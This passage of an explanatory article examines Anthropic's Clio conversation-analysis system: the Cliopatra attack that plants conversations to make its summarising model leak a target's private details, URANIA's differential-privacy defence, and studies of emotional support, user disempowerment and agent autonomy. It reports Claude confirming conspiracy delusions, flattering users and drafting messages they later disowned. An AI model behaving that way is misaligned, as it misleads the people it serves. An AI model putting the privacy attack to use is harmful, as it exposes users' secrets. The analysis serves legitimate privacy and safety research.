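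Anthropic's own reports support them on volume. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. The attack authors cite a later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that by October new defences had cut the data taken in such campaigns by around 90 to 99%. The same defences might not stop an attack on Clio, because the attacker needs only to get conversations into the record, not to collect Claude's answers.

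Besides planting enough conversations, an attacker needs the target's conversation to be in Clio's sample. Suppose that Clio samples one conversation in 1,000 and requires 50 in a cluster. An attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to expect 50 in the sample, which is well within the range of those campaigns. But the target's own conversation would still have only a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, however many the attacker planted. In the Cliopatra experiments, the target was always in the sample. Anthropic's case is therefore strong when the attacker wants one particular person's secret from one conversation, but weaker if that person returned to the subject many times or if the attacker would accept any of several thousand victims. Annamalai and colleagues have not yet tested an attack on many people at once.

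Clio hides any category with too few users, but a reader can sometimes work out the missing number without planting anything. Suppose a cluster of 100 conversations is reported as 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", with the "high" category hidden. The remaining 1% must be one conversation that showed high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a harm in itself, because it doesn't reveal whose conversation it was. It would become harmful if other information led a reader to that person.

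### URANIA and the price of a guarantee

Under differential privacy, every published count would contain some random noise, so the subtraction would no longer give a certain answer. URANIA, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, extends this protection to written descriptions. Peter Kairouz co-wrote both the URANIA and Cliopatra papers, so they are not fully independent criticisms of Clio.

URANIA guarantees that adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result only slightly. For two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E, the system M must satisfy:

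Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) allows for a very small chance of failure. When ε is 1, including a person's conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the allowance for δ. When ε is 25, the limit is about 72 billion times, which provides almost no formal guarantee of privacy.

URANIA first finds cluster centres with a noisy form of k-means. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample, and URANIA adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model writes the description using only the most frequent keywords. Because it receives no conversations or summaries, it cannot repeat private sentences from them, whatever instructions an attacker plants.

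This removes a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues compared URANIA with a simplified version of Clio on the public LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset and measured how many topics appeared in both sets of descriptions. The total ε below is the sum of the ε for each step, including making the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topic overlap | Judge preferred URANIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 0.907 | not tested |
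| Very low | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. A model acting as judge still preferred URANIA's description of a given conversation most of the time, perhaps because the keywords made it more focused. But both systems scored poorly when the judge rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5. The loss of topics is a particular problem for Clio's purpose, because an analyst looking for unforeseen uses needs the small, unusual clusters, which are probably the first to disappear.

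Annamalai and colleagues ran Cliopatra against URANIA and found that, with Claude models, even weak privacy settings made the attack less accurate. The attacker's answers were right 48% of the time at an ε of 25 and 65% at 50, compared with 100% against Clio. An attacker who is wrong about half the time can't be confident about a particular target. With Qwen models, however, the answers were still always right at an ε of 50. URANIA's guarantee covers only a single conversation, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations has much weaker protection.

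Google now uses the method on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Gemini to create or edit images, data to which Google restricts access especially tightly. The study looks for broad trends, so losing the small clusters matters less than it would in a search for new kinds of abuse. Other researchers are trying to reduce the loss. *SHIP* (2026) introduces a newer differentially private method and compares it with other systems, including URANIA, which it describes as a private version of Clio.

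## Later studies of emotional support, AI agents and outside researchers' questions

Clio's first published results were mostly about what people ask Claude to do. From 2025, McCain and his colleagues used it for harder questions, such as how conversations affect users and how closely people supervise an AI that acts on its own. McCain is first author of two of these studies and second author of a third. Three outside groups ran their own studies in 2026.

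### Emotional support

McCain is listed first among the 15 authors on Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The team started with about 4.5 million Claude conversations from Free and Pro users between 6 and 18 April 2025. They first used Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify conversations that were mainly for producing content, such as a story or a cover letter, and set those aside. Haiku then sorted the rest into counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic role-play, sexual role-play or "other".

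The six named categories contained 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most of these were about advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it.

A broader definition would give a somewhat higher share. In a separate sample, the team had Claude judge whether each conversation mattered emotionally to the user. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that 14% of the conversations judged to matter fell outside all six categories, often because the person wanted medical information or asked what a dream meant.

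Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. It usually did so for safety reasons, for example when someone wanted advice on dangerous weight loss. The researchers thought that with so little resistance, people can talk about sensitive subjects without fear of judgement, but may also get used to an "endless empathy" that no friend could offer.

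People checked Claude's labels by classifying 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. They agreed with Claude on 84% of the conversation types and 90% of the judgements about resistance. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a labeller that always answered "no" would have scored about as well if resistance was as rare in those 100 conversations as in the whole study.

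The most widely reported finding was that, on average, people ended conversations slightly more positive than they began. In conversations with at least six messages from the user, Haiku rated the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

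The team compared the beginning and end of a single conversation, with no follow-up and no comparison group, so the result does not show that talking to Claude made anyone feel better for long. People also tend to state a problem first and discuss it more calmly afterwards, which would raise the score even if they felt no better. Haiku's instructions were to rate only how people expressed themselves, whatever the subject. In one example from the instructions, a person who feels "such peace thinking about death" is rated as positive.

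McCain told Axios (*How Claude became an emotional support bot*, 2025) that the team could not claim lasting emotional benefits, but that "the absence of clear negative spirals is reassuring". In the same article, the physician and researcher Eric Topol called for large, rigorous trials that follow people for longer. McCain's reassurance is reasonable for a typical conversation, but it does not extend to the cases that worry people most. The study left out extreme use and the reinforcement of delusions, and it could not follow one person across conversations to look for dependence.

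### Harm to users' judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for some of those cases. McCain is the second of four authors, after Mrinank Sharma, who also worked at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they otherwise would not, or write a public comment for them that does not express what they think. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert does not count by itself.

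A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for this harm. Doctors have similar potential to cause harm because patients rely on their account of an illness, but this reliance does not harm most patients. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened a sample of 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then graded the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

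Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This grade covers confirming a delusion and supplying fabricated information. In one group of conversations, Claude told people that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them, using words like "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote out romantic messages in full and told people how long to wait before sending them.

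The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to the same conversation to say so.

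About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the sample, which lowered the overall rate.

When events are this rare, small grading errors can greatly change the measured rate. If Opus wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The human check can't rule this out. More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a person's, but this measure counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

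The researchers graded more than 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of harm, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average where they had acted against their values. This makes sense, because people who have been misled don't know it, unlike people who regret an action.

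Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging reply. The finding still matters because developers use human preferences to train models. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often Claude gave disempowering replies. Such training may therefore not make the problem much worse, but it won't fix it.

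Potential for harm in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around then, but the people leaving ratings may also have changed, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

Anthropic has since used conversation data to work on sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It later studied personal guidance in about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships.

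### How long agents work alone

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026 with McCain as the first of 20 authors, is about people who give AI work to do instead of asking it for advice. The researchers define an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. They studied Claude Code sessions and about one million separate actions that Claude took inside other companies' software.

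In Claude Code they could time how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed over several months. The cutoff for the longest one in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. Duration is an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

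Claude Code normally asks permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The researchers conclude that as people gain experience, they move from checking every step to watching for problems.

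That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The comparison also covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped more often than people interrupted it. Nobody checked whether it stopped at the right moments.

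In other companies' software, the researchers could see individual actions but not whole sessions. Claude labeled 73% of these actions as involving a person in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. People who checked the labels found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not, so 73% is an upper limit. Some of the riskiest groups of actions, such as apparent thefts of access keys, were probably security tests.

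The researchers argue from this evidence that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells products that such a rule would slow down, and counting interruptions does not show whether people step in before damage is done. In a later study, from June 2026, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a coding session but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

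### Outside researchers' questions

Anthropic's staff chose the questions in all of these studies. In the pilot that began in February 2026, three outside groups chose the questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. After trials on WildChat, Anthropic ran their questions on conversations from April and May.

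The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential company information, and accuracy. The groups could otherwise publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic also withheld or edited clusters that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why each time. Anthropic gives these shares for the clusters it reviewed:

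| Group | Sample | Clusters edited or removed | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | about 250,000 Claude.ai chats | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | about 250,000 Claude.ai chats | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | about 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one entire question, which Anthropic dropped because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading results.

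These terms still leave Anthropic in control of access. It picked groups it already knew and trusted, ran every query, and had the final say over which data to share. It can also decline to repeat the exercise. Anthropic could also use its right to check accuracy to dispute conclusions it doesn't like.

Anthropic says it used its rights narrowly. It says it did not steer questions based on whether the answers would flatter the company, and that it requested corrections only to descriptions of the method. It left the final decision about the data to its Societal Impacts team and published exactly what the groups had received. Other researchers can therefore check how the groups interpreted the results, but they can't see the removed clusters or check Claude's labels against the conversations. None of the findings so far would do the company much harm, so the promise of independence has not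 been seriously tested. Anthropic says the pilot was slow and expensive, and it has not decided how far to expand it.

Stanford published its full results in November 2026. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that people bring Claude more important work than earlier research had suggested. They classed 56% of tasks as "consequential" or "high stakes", meaning that mistakes would affect other people, be hard to undo or cost a lot. Legal and financial questions ranked highest.

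Anthropic's summary of the pilot wrongly describes this as "over half of Claude conversations". The 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task to assess. About 37% of all conversations involved consequential or high-stakes tasks.

In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. Claude more often did most of the work by itself on routine tasks, such as making a slide deck (59%). People generally reworked what Claude gave them, and they used it unchanged less often as the stakes rose. But they reworked it less often for high-stakes tasks (52%) than for consequential ones (60%), and more often asked Claude to explain its answer. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken on the tasks where it matters most.

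About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained "friction", which the Stanford group defined broadly as anything that slowed the user down. The most common cause, in 42% of these cases, was a vague request that Claude misunderstood. Users tried to fix the problem 79% of the time. Challenging Claude's reasoning worked better than rewording the request.

The main weakness is that the group could check few of Claude's labels. For each question, they compared Claude's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement was 56% at first, so they rewrote the questions until it reached 100% on the same conversations. If Claude mislabeled one conversation in ten, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of labeling ten new conversations correctly, and reusing the same examples makes perfect agreement even easier to reach.

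Anthropic lists the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. Early results from Oxford suggest that people are more positive when Claude is warm and push back when it refuses or disagrees. But Claude may be warmer to people who are already cheerful, so its warmth may not be the cause. Claude also labelled its own behaviour and the user's mood from the same text, which could make the two seem more closely linked than they are.

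METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It divides Claude's estimate of how long a task would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. METR (2026) had tried a similar method on transcripts from seven of its staff, and its estimates of the speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. In the pilot, early results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, though correlated estimates can still be consistently too high.

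### What the pilot taught about measurement

Anthropic's staff normally spend weeks rewording a question before they rely on the answers. The outside groups could not do this, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. Testing questions on WildChat was a poor substitute, and some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

The pilot led Anthropic to publish guidance on reading the results, much of it about questions that force an answer. If researchers ask about every user's attitude to running, Claude will find one, and might infer that a person who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting down. If they ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will name a fault every time, however small. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option or filter the conversations first.

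Cluster descriptions also tend to make things sound worse than they are. The instructions for writing them slightly favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour, because Anthropic built the system partly to find abuse. A description can label ordinary help with a legal question "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreeing with someone "uncritical sycophancy". Because cluster sizes also vary from run to run, Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters only to understand what it looks like. The 2024 accuracy figures cover only topics, so they don't show how accurately the system judges emotion or Claude's behaviour.

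McCain's three studies mostly avoid the worst of these problems. The 2.9% share of emotional conversations came from fixed categories that included "other", and people checked a sample of the labels. The mood scores are less reliable, because Haiku had to rate every conversation, although it could answer "neutral", and the team tested its ratings mainly on film reviews and tweets. It matched the correct label for 68% of the tweets.

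The rates in *Who's in Charge?* also came from fixed grades, with "none" as an option, but Sharma and colleagues relied on clusters to explain how the harm happens. They had Opus read the cluster descriptions and count how often each pattern appeared, and concluded from the counts that flattering agreement was the most common way of distorting someone's view of reality. That conclusion depends on descriptions that may be exaggerated, and the researchers noticed during development that some did not faithfully match the conversations.

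The agent study has the most reliable numbers because Claude Code recorded how long Claude worked, whether the user had turned on automatic approval and when someone interrupted. Unlike those records, the scores for risk, independence and human involvement are Claude's judgements, so they depend on how the questions were worded.
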